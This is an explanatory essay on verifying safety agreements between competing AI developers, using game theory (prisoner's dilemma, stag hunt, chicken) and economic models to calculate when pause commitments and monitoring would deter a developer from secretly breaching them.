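# How to check whether safety agreements between competing AI developers would hold

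## Safety commitments between AI developers and what it means to verify them

The companies that build the most capable AI systems compete for customers, staff and investment. They have also promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, hold back any model that lacks adequate safeguards and let outsiders examine their work. A safety commitment like these is a stated rule for a developer's future conduct, and it binds the developer only to the extent that breaking it is impossible or would leave it worse off. Checking whether a set of commitments would hold means asking, before anyone relies on it, whether any party would do better by breaking it. Most of the method comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, but most of the facts needed to apply it have to come from inside the companies.

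At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, also at Davos, said of a slower pace, "I would prefer that," but added that it is very hard to have "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down." Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask why coordination should be so hard in *Racing to Ruin*, an economic model of firms that compete under a shared risk of disaster.

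Hassabis and Amodei were answering slightly different questions. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* places Hassabis's "I think so" and Amodei's preference for a slower pace in separate panels. The longer quotation in Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop* shows that by "they" Amodei meant geopolitical adversaries who are building the same technology. He worried much less about Google. In remarks quoted by SmarterX, he said that without chip sales to China, the contest would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out." That confidence deserves its own test, since even two friendly companies can't be sure what the other does in private.

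### What developers have promised by late 2026

The oldest commitments are the ones that companies write for themselves. In September 2023, Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to set levels of capability and risk. By Anthropic's count, more than 16 companies had committed to similar plans by the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Each company can rewrite its own plan. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a way to link such promises. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work as well. All of them would resume once they met agreed safety conditions. This is a conditional commitment, which applies only while others do their part.

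In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", in which they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as quoted by Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. OpenAI endorsed the aim in a statement that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

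That September, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, every leading developer would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, some of which would need government support to be lawful. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Only the first step is a commitment, and Anthropic made it alone. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Altman then said OpenAI would adopt it too.

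On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories did acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," according to the text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). None of the four layers limits how fast a company can develop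 AI.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York law already requires developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, which are reports on a model's capabilities and risks. Neither requirement slows developers down. Export controls have had a more visible effect. Fortune reported that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with them.

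In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, the first of his steps. He also outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. A month later, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi judged that the developers were letting evaluators in but not giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. This is one commentator's reading, but the value of the commitment depends on how much access evaluators get.

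| Arrangement | Who takes on a duty | What the duty is | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Each company, by its own choice | Test for dangerous capabilities; add safeguards at set thresholds | Mainly the company itself | Reputation |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nobody | None; a request to the US government | Nobody | Nothing |
| Amodei's step 1 | Anthropic; OpenAI has said it will follow | Give outside evaluators employee-like access | The evaluators | Reputation |
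| Amodei's steps 2 and 3 | Nobody yet | Common standards and limits on pace, then an international understanding | Undecided | Undecided |
| White House Accord | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Four layers of control and audit | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Reputation; no legal penalty |
| Information-sharing bodies, such as the industry's Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Pass on agreed kinds of safety information | Mainly the members | At most, exclusion and the loss of what others share |
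| State law in California and New York | Large developers | Publish safety frameworks and system cards | State authorities | Civil penalties, in California up to $1 million per violation |

The promise Hassabis and Amodei discussed in Davos, to slow down as long as others do, appears only in the row where nobody has yet taken on a duty. The last row shows how a penalty can change the promise itself, since a developer that expects a fine for breaking its published commitments has a reason to publish ones that are hard to break. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. thezvi takes this as evidence that a company will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and follow a different one "for real".

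### Two meanings of "verify"

Verifying an agreement may mean analysing its rules before it starts, to test whether each party has reason to comply, or inspecting the parties while it runs, to find out whether they did. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), an early survey of ways to support developers' claims with evidence, is mostly about inspection. It defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and arguments. But it also asks whether a developer can verify that its competitors "will follow best practices rather than cut corners", and inspecting past conduct cannot fully answer a question about the future. A footnote acknowledges this limit, stating that some important claims cannot be verified and that governments and standards bodies are needed to align developers' incentives with the public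 interest.

Suppose two developers agree to cap the computing power of their training runs. An analyst who tests the incentives compares what a developer would gain from a secret run above the cap with what it would lose once its rival found out and resumed full speed. The result depends on how long the run would stay secret. A breach that the rival discovers within a week gains almost nothing, but one that stays hidden for a year may decide the race. The analyst can't work out the detection time from theory alone, but inspectors can estimate it, for instance by arranging for a company to hide a harmless test run and timing how long they take to find it. The analyst then uses their estimate in the comparison.

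A clean record of compliance is weaker evidence than it looks if no one has checked whether the company had an incentive to break its commitment. A company that promised to pause at a danger threshold it has never reached has kept its promise, but it has not yet had a reason to break it. Its record is therefore little evidence of what it would do if it had a dangerous model and a rival two months behind.

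### Players, payoffs and three games

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff for each player in every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number for how good that player considers the outcome, which may depend on profit, safety and anything else the player cares about. In the table below, the players are developers A and B. Each can either pace (hold capability growth to the speed at which safety work advances) or race (develop at full speed). The numbers only rank the outcomes, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst, and A's payoff comes first.

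| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A player's best response is the strategy that gives them the most, given what the other player does. If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore A's best response in both cases. A strategy that is best whatever the other player does is called dominant, and racing is dominant for both players. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The only equilibrium in this table is the lower right cell, where both race and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both paced. This game is called the prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which two suspects each do better by testifying against the other, but both end up worse off than if they had kept silent.

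Labeling the four payoffs makes it easier to compare this game with others, because their ranking determines which game it is. T is the payoff for an unanswered breach (racing while the other paces), C for joint restraint, R for an open race, and S for waiting while the rival advances.

| Game | T | C | R | S | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Both race |
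| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Both pace, or both race |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | One races while the other paces |

The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Joint restraint is the best outcome for both, and neither wants to break it. The danger is doubt: a developer that expects its rival to race will race as well. In chicken, named after two drivers who steer at each other until one swerves, an open race is the worst outcome of all, worse even than falling behind. Each developer would give way if it were certain that the other would not, and so each wants to look like the one that will not. (Chicken also has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random, with a real chance of the crash.)

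Transformer and Axios both described the developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, but the Davos remarks do not establish that. Favouring a joint pause shows only that a developer prefers C to R, and C is higher than R in all three games. To tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, we would need to know whether a developer would still pause if it were sure that its rivals would pause and that its own breach would go unnoticed. The answer changes what an agreement has to contain. Good information about what the others are doing can be enough to keep everyone pacing in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it achieves nothing unless a developer also loses something by breaching the agreement.

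In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether a firm keeps racing depends on the level of risk. Each of two identical firms earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does, and advancing the frontier risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If its rival has stopped, a firm gains by continuing as long as the percentage growth in its profits exceeds the rate of disaster risk. If another month of development would raise profits by 3 per cent and carry a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the firm continues. At a 4 per cent chance it stops. So when risk is low a firm races whatever its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and when risk is high it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops, as in the stag hunt. In a second model, Fudenberg and Koh allow firms to slow down, pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. They find in *Cooperating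 Against Catastrophe* (2026) that racing is the only equilibrium at low risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria at intermediate risk, and pacing is the only equilibrium at high risk.

Both models assume that the firms know how large the risk is and agree about it, which real negotiators cannot assume. Developers who disagree about the danger may have different incentives in the same negotiation. One may think it needs only reassurance that the other will comply, while the other would break the agreement as soon as it could do so undetected.

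### Choosing the rules, and three ways they fail

Game theorists usually take the rules as given and work out what the players will do. Mechanism design works in the other direction, choosing rules that lead self-interested parties, each with private information, to do what the designer wants. A standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If a bidder understates what the item is worth to her, she doesn't lower the price she would pay, and she risks losing the item at a price she would have accepted. Her best choice is therefore to bid honestly, even though nobody else knows what the item is worth to her. Economists call such rules incentive-compatible.

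AI developers also hold private information about what their unreleased models can do and what has gone wrong in testing. A rule that makes a developer pause alone whenever it reports a dangerous capability penalizes honest reporting. Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which the other developers pause as well, reduces this penalty, but it also gives trailing developers a reason to report dangerous capabilities too readily. Voluntary rules must also meet a participation condition: each party must do better inside the agreement, even with the burdens it imposes, than outside it, or it will not sign.

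An agreement between developers can fail because one of them secretly breaks it. For example, a company might announce a pause but keep training a model on rented servers under another project's name. It receives the payoff T for as long as the others believe it has paused, and the breach is worth more the longer the company can hide its progress. This is why Fudenberg and Koh find pacing harder to sustain when firms' internal capabilities stay hidden until release.

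An agreement can also fail through a misreport, meaning a statement that is knowingly false, incomplete or late. Suppose a company's testers find that a new model can break into well-defended computer networks, which would trigger a pause under the agreement, but the company records the test as inconclusive. Every later step then follows the rules but relies on a false record.

The remaining danger is that one party makes a binding commitment too early. Suppose that before talks on a slowdown begin, a company signs contracts to deliver a stronger model every quarter, with ruinous penalties for delay. It can then truthfully tell its rivals that it is unable to slow down. If the game is chicken, their best response is to slow down without it, and the company wins the race because it committed first. If two companies sign such contracts in the same month, neither can slow down.

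## Writing an agreement down as a game

To find out which of these failures threatens a particular agreement, an analyst first writes the agreement down as a game. The analyst lists the players, their strategies, their payoffs, who acts first, and what each party sees before acting. Published commitments usually specify two or three of these, and the analyst has to supply the rest.

### Who can do what, and when

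Under Amodei's offer, embedded evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In the game, the two companies act in turn, since OpenAI had seen Anthropic's promise before it said it would follow. The evaluators also choose how hard to look and whom to tell, and if a company can end their access, their interests belong in the game too. Each company has more than two actions, since it can admit evaluators and still keep one project out of their sight. The game also includes the rule on what evaluators may disclose, because neither company can see how much access the other really gives unless the evaluators are free to say so.

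A pledge to pause is harder to write down. Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic could change the policy, in addition to the two actions the pledge allows when read literally, which are to pause or to break its word. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always do this, and that the policy had always warned it might if other developers did not adopt similar commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that post objected that the old policy read as unconditional, and that a conditional policy could have said so directly.

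The two readings describe different games. An unconditional pledge binds Anthropic whatever its rivals do, while under a conditional pledge a rival can release Anthropic from its duty by racing, and both companies know this. Revising a policy also differs from breaking it in secret, because Anthropic logs each revision publicly and rivals can respond at once.

A fourth action is to avoid declaring that a model has crossed the threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, reports that Anthropic gave this as one reason for the rewrite, because crossing a high threshold triggered such burdensome duties that the company had an incentive not to declare it. An analyst who includes only "pause" and "continue" will miss the other two actions, which are likelier ways to avoid pausing.

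Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the two kinds of promise. It lists what the company plans to do whatever others do, and separately lists the measures that the whole industry ought to take, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. For those it makes competitor-contingent commitments, which apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A policy in this form is much easier to write down as a game, but whoever writes the game must still specify which developers are relevant and what evidence would make Anthropic confident.

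### Words to fix first

The parties must fix the meaning of some words before anyone can tell compliance from a breach. PC Gamer summarizes the old pledge as a halt until "adequate safety measures were in place". If each developer decides for itself what is adequate, it can resume whenever it likes and still claim to have complied. Version 3.4 calls for a "strong argument" that a system is safe, and acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. To make either phrase usable, the parties have to specify a test, a passing result, an outside judge, and a deadline for the judge's decision.

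"Significant lead" poses a different problem, because a lead can be measured in more than one way. Suppose an agreement requires a developer to pause only if it holds a significant lead, which the parties define as nine months. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between two rival powers, distinguishes the calendar lag (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from the catch-up time (how long the leader could stand still before the follower drew level). In Gan's illustration, the lag is six months and the catch-up time is twelve. The catch-up time is longer because the follower at first makes 81 per cent of its progress by absorbing what the leader has already discovered, and it has less left to absorb as the gap closes. The leader would therefore have to pause if the agreement measured its lead by catch-up time, but not if it used the calendar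 lag.

A numerical threshold can still be ambiguous. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold at AI that doubles the rate of progress. Anthropic (2026) recorded in its change log that readers could take this to mean either twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. These are very different thresholds, because doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress. Version 3.1 specified progress in capabilities, and version 3.4 gives an example: if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by about 81. Anthropic itself still determines whether the rate has doubled. Dates can be unclear too. An earlier version called for evaluations every three months without clearly defining the interval, and Anthropic finished one round three days late. It then clarified the rule and lengthened the interval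 to six months.

### Putting numbers on the payoffs

No commitment specifies its payoffs, so Gan builds them from quantities that are easier to argue about one at a time. Y is the value of surviving, regardless of who ends up in front. Z is the extra value of being in control, and χ is the share of that control a party can expect when neither side has broken away. The probability of catastrophe is p₀ if nobody races, p₁ if one party does and p₂ if both do. Racing has a cost c, and pausing has a cost d. A catastrophe wipes out Y and Z, but the parties still bear the costs.

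Gan sets Y at 1, Z at 4 and χ at one half. The three probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. He chose these numbers to illustrate a game between two countries, and he says he has no evidence to guide the values of survival and control. Here the players are two developers, and control means a lasting lead over the industry. The numbers are useful for seeing how a verdict depends on its inputs, but not for predicting what any real company would do.

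| Payoff | Outcome for the developer | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | It races, the other pauses | (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| C | Both pause | (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| R | Both race | (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| S | It pauses, the other races | (1 − p₁)Y − d | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Since T > C > R > S, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Without an agreement, both developers race and get 1.0 each. If both paused, each would gain 1.5, of which 0.9 comes from the lower risk and 0.6 from the money saved. The saving depends on Gan's assumption that racing costs more than pausing, but pausing may cost more for a company that relies on sales of new models or has promised its investors growth.

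If the danger of an open race, p₂, rises and everything else stays the same, R falls, because R equals 3 × (1 − p₂) − 0.8. S stays at 0.6 because only one developer races in that outcome. R and S are equal when p₂ is about 0.53. When p₂ is 0.6, R is 0.4 and the ranking becomes T > C > S > R, which changes the game from a prisoner's dilemma to chicken.

Greater danger can, in one respect, make an agreement harder to keep. Suppose developer A discovers that B has secretly resumed. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing too (1.0 against 0.6), so B has to take the threat of retaliation seriously. In chicken, A does better by staying paused (0.6 against 0.4), and if B knows this, it has little reason to fear discovery. Gan's proof that monitoring can deter a breach therefore requires R to exceed S.

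Chicken can also end worse than with one developer racing and the other giving way. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each races with probability 7/9, so both race about 60 per cent of the time. The figure of 0.53 is also not extreme for this literature. Gan also simulates a rapid takeoff, using a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and gets an 80 per cent probability of catastrophe when both sides race at full speed. With that figure, the formula would give R = −0.2.

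### When developers can respond to each other

In Gan's table, each side decides once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the second of the two models by Fudenberg and Koh, firms can respond to each other, because each chooses a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (a race). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the frontier is the capability of the more capable firm. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, and it rises at a constant speed g between zero and one. No disaster can happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends their profits for good. The hazard may jump as soon as the frontier passes the threshold, and it never falls as the gap between them grows. Even during a pause, the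 hazard lasts until safety methods catch up with the frontier.

Each unit of a firm's capability raises its profit at a proportional rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it at a smaller rate β. To compare hazards of different shapes, Fudenberg and Koh convert each into an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give a race starting at the threshold the same value.

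Their Theorem 1 compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where 1 − g is the extra speed a firm gets by racing instead of keeping level with safety. If both firms race, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's progress offsets part of the gain from its own. When the effective hazard is below this lower cutoff, racing together is worth more than pacing together, and the firms race. If a firm's rival will race regardless, the rival's progress hurts the firm either way, so by slowing down it gives up the full return on its own extra speed, (1 − g)α. It races too as long as the effective hazard is no higher than that. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing briefly even if its rival never slows down.

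If the own-capability return is 2, the rival's effect β is 1 and the safety speed g is one half, the cutoffs are ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5 and ½ × 2 = 1.0. They differ by (1 − g)β, so the more each firm's progress hurts the other, the wider the range in which the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with these numbers and an effective hazard of 0.9, measuring payoffs per unit of a firm's current profit. Two firms that start level at the threshold get 0.4 each if they pace forever and 0.3448 each if they race forever, so both prefer pacing. If one firm instead has a lead of 0.1 and slows down alone, its rival, moving twice as fast, draws level after 0.2 units of time. Until then, the leader's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 1 and the rival's lowers it at the same rate, so its profit stays constant. At the model's discount rate of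 3, that period is worth 0.1504 to the leader. Both firms then race, which adds 0.1892 after discounting. The leader's total is 0.3396, less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing at once.

Slowing down alone lowers the leader's payoff by only about 1.5 per cent, but that is enough for it to refuse. Slowing down would be worthwhile if the rival started to pace once it caught up, so in this middle range an agreement has to convince each firm that the other will stop racing when they are level. Fudenberg and Koh show that a conditional commitment can do this. Both firms pace, and if either ever deviates, both race from then on. This works provided that pacing gives the firms at least as high a payoff as racing and the hazard never gets so high that the threat to race stops being credible. The firms also have to see each other's progress.

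Even above the upper cutoff, the leading firm does not always slow down. Under the pacing strategy in Theorem 1, it does so only when that is its best choice. If the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety would mean a long period of lost growth and continued danger, so the leader keeps racing. Faster safety research has a limited benefit. At a safety speed of 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, but the effective hazard also falls because racing firms pull away from the threshold only slowly. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard rises in proportion to distance from the threshold, a racing equilibrium can persist however close the speed of safety comes to the speed of development.

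### Why other models reach other verdicts

Firms in this model cannot invest in safety, which improves at its own pace. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead assumes that each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. Dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and raises the risk. A firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, but the firms race anyway.

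Dziuda explained why in an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, she said, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." The assumption behind this is that one firm's withdrawal does little to reduce the danger. In Gan's example, by contrast, withdrawal halves it, from 0.4 to 0.2. Changing that assumption changes the result. With p₂ at 0.6 and p₁ at 0.2, a developer whose rival races prefers to wait. If p₁ is also 0.6, waiting brings no safety: S falls to 0.2, R is still 0.4, and the developer joins the race. (T falls to 1.2, so the game becomes a stag hunt, and neither developer would break a joint pause.)

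Market structure also affects the choice of policy. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring the goal closer, but can raise or lower the risk depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources may go to safety as well as speed, so a cap on computing power could do harm. According to UChicago Harris, the model also implies that a firm that credibly commits to a slower, safer course will lead its rivals to slow down. In a game of chicken, the same commitment would encourage them to race.

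Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful about states and superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at almost all economically relevant work. In their preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, two states each choose to race or to pause. A win by a racing state carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, while a pausing state may still win and adds no risk. A safe win is worth 1, and the harm from losing control can be many times that. An older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did not allow the harm to exceed the value of winning.

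Whether the states race or pause then depends on the size of that cost. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, the formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. Below the lower threshold, both states race. Between the two, each pauses if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt. Above the higher one, each pauses whatever the other does. When one state is ahead, at some costs the leader pauses while the other races to overtake it.

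In Gan's formulas, too, pausing becomes more attractive as survival becomes more valuable, and when Y is above 8 it is the better choice whatever the rival does. At intermediate values, though, Gan's example is a game of chicken, while Roussel and colleagues find a stag hunt. The difference again comes from how much withdrawing reduces the risk. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if one of two equal states pauses, the risk falls only from 15 per cent to about 12, because the other will probably win and its system is as dangerous as before. Pausing alone is therefore not worthwhile, and each state waits for the other.

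Doubling the model's parameter for this technological uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers their thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. The same parameter also sets how much speed a state gains by cutting corners, so part of the apparent benefit of uncertainty may come from making cheating less useful. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and government summits to argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. These are good evidence of growing worry, but they don't show how many times worse than a safe win any government considers a loss of control, and the formulas require that ratio.

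A model by RAND, a US research institute, compares the perceived advantage of moving first with the perceived risks, and its results suggest that incentives will keep favouring acceleration. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds two opposite distortions: a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, but firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Of the four payoffs, this learning raises S.

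### Testing how far the verdict depends on the numbers

Since nobody knows the true payoffs, an analyst should vary each one and see when the conclusion changes. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has interactive charts for this, where readers enter their own probability of catastrophe. With Gan's numbers, the check can be done by hand. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma while T exceeds C, C exceeds R and R exceeds S, and the margins are 0.7, 1.5 and 0.4. The smallest margin is between racing and waiting. If a developer that waits could learn enough from its rival's mistakes to add more than 0.4 to S, the game would become chicken. A certain penalty of more than 0.7 for breaking a joint pause would make it a stag hunt.

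The inputs behind the payoffs can be varied in the same way, one at a time:

| Input | Gan's value | Change that alters the verdict | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe probability, both race (p₂) | 0.4 | Above 0.53 | Chicken |
| Catastrophe probability, one races (p₁) | 0.2 | Above 0.34 | Stag hunt |
| Catastrophe probability, nobody races (p₀) | 0.1 | None between 0 and 0.2 | Still a prisoner's dilemma |
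| Value of control (Z) | 4 | Between 2 and 2.67 | Chicken |
| | | Below 2 | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |
| Value of survival (Y) | 1 | Between 3 and 8 | Chicken |
| | | Above 8 | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |
| Cost of racing (c) | 0.8 | Between 1.2 and 1.5 | Chicken |
| | | Above 1.5 | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |
| Cost of pausing (d) | 0.2 | Above 1.7 | Both prefer an open race to a joint pause |

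Some of these changes are large, such as a ninefold rise in the cost of pausing. Others, such as the difference between 0.4 and 0.53, are much smaller than the disagreements among people who work on AI risk. An agreement between developers should therefore hold whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or chicken.

Changing one input at a time can still mislead. Raising p₁ alone to 0.35 gives a stag hunt, and raising p₂ alone to 0.6 gives chicken. With both changes, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and no conflict remains.

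The developers may also disagree about the danger. Suppose A puts the danger of an open race at 0.4, B puts it at 0.6, and each knows what the other thinks. A races whatever B does, and B, expecting this, prefers to wait. A then gets 3.2, more than the 2.5 it would get from a joint pause, so it has no reason to sign. An uneven division of control can have the same effect. If both put the danger at 0.4, but A could expect 68 per cent of the control and B 32 per cent, B would again wait, and A would get slightly less from a joint pause than without one.

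## Calculating how much monitoring deters a secret breach

In the running example, a developer gets 2.5 if both sides show restraint and 3.2 if it breaches the agreement and its rival never responds, so it gains 0.7 by cheating. That gain disappears if the rival is likely enough to discover the breach in time to respond. Gan calculates how likely discovery has to be and whether the parties would pay for the monitoring required.

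In his game, the leader proposes a monitoring rate m, the expected number of true findings per month while a breach is under way. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, each party pays for the monitoring in advance, then decides whether to pause or secretly advance without seeing the other's choice. A finding helps only if it arrives within the response window w, the period when the other party can still respond before the breach becomes decisive. A party that learns of a breach in time can either resume development, which puts both in an open race, or stay paused.

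### The least monitoring that deters and the most the parties will buy

Findings arrive at random at an average rate of m per month, so the chance that none arrives during a window of w months is e^(−mw). The chance that at least one arrives is 1 − e^(−mw). If none arrives in time, the breaching developer gets T. If one does and its rival resumes, it gets R. Complying pays C. A developer therefore gains nothing by a breach when

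e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C.

Subtracting R from both sides gives e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R, and taking logarithms gives the lowest monitoring rate that deters:

m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w.

With the example's payoffs, the logarithm is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or about 0.383. Gan sets the window at 12 months, so m must be at least 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, the average wait for a finding is 31 months, and the chance of one within the window is about 32 per cent. This is enough because the developer has more to lose than to gain. A successful breach adds 0.7 to its payoff, while discovery subtracts 1.5. With a 68 per cent chance of success and a 32 per cent chance of discovery, the expected gain equals the expected loss.

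At this threshold, a developer with exactly these payoffs would not attempt a breach, but an attempt would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. That is a risk if rivals have misjudged the payoffs. Suppose the developer values control at 5 instead of 4. Its payoffs become 4.0 for a breach, 2.95 for joint restraint and 1.3 for an open race, and deterring it requires 0.041 findings a month. Under monitoring designed for the original payoffs, it would breach and probably succeed.

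Parties who want protection against such mistakes can set a maximum β for the chance that a breach succeeds. The monitoring rate must then be at least ln(1/β)/w. For a maximum of 10 per cent and a window w of 12 months, the minimum rate is 0.19 findings a month, six times the deterrence threshold.

Monitoring also has to be worth its price. Gan assumes that each party pays 27 units of payoff for each unit of m, so the threshold rate of 0.032 costs it 0.86. That is more than half of the 1.5 it gains when both pause instead of racing. It will sign only if some of that gain is left, which gives an upper limit:

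m ≤ (C − R) / (cost per unit of monitoring) = 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056.

At the start of the pause, any rate between 0.032 and 0.056 both deters a breach and leaves each party better off than in an open race. The stricter standard, which caps a breach's chance of success at 10 per cent, requires a much higher rate. Even at 0.056, a breach would succeed about 51 per cent of the time, and the parties could afford to meet the stricter standard only if the cost per unit fell from 27 to below 8. A government that wanted to meet it could pay for the monitoring itself, since the upper limit on the rate reflects only the parties' own spending.

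Even at a rate inside the range, both developers still race after signing if each expects the other to, because a developer that pauses while its rival races gets less than R. Monitoring makes joint restraint an equilibrium, but joint racing is still one too.

### Whether the rival would really resume

Discovery deters a breach only if R exceeds S, meaning the rival would rather resume development than keep waiting. Gan breaks the example's margin of 0.4 into three parts. By resuming, the rival recovers an expected 1.2 in control, but it pays 0.6 more in development costs and loses 0.2 because the race makes catastrophe more likely.

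If S exceeds R, as in chicken, the rival would stay paused even after a finding of a breach, so no amount of monitoring deters one. This problem arises when Gan replaces the example's chosen risks with those from his simulation of a rapid takeoff, which puts the probability of catastrophe at 80 per cent in an open race and 2.3 per cent after a 36-month joint pause. At those odds the leader would not restart, so nothing enforces the agreement on the first day. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. By month 10.4 the necessary monitoring costs too much. The agreement can therefore enforce itself for only about four months, and the parties need some other reason to comply before that period begins.

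Lower risk does not solve the problem either. In a milder version, where an open race carries a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat to resume is credible from the start. But a pause is worth so much less that the parties are willing to pay for monitoring only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

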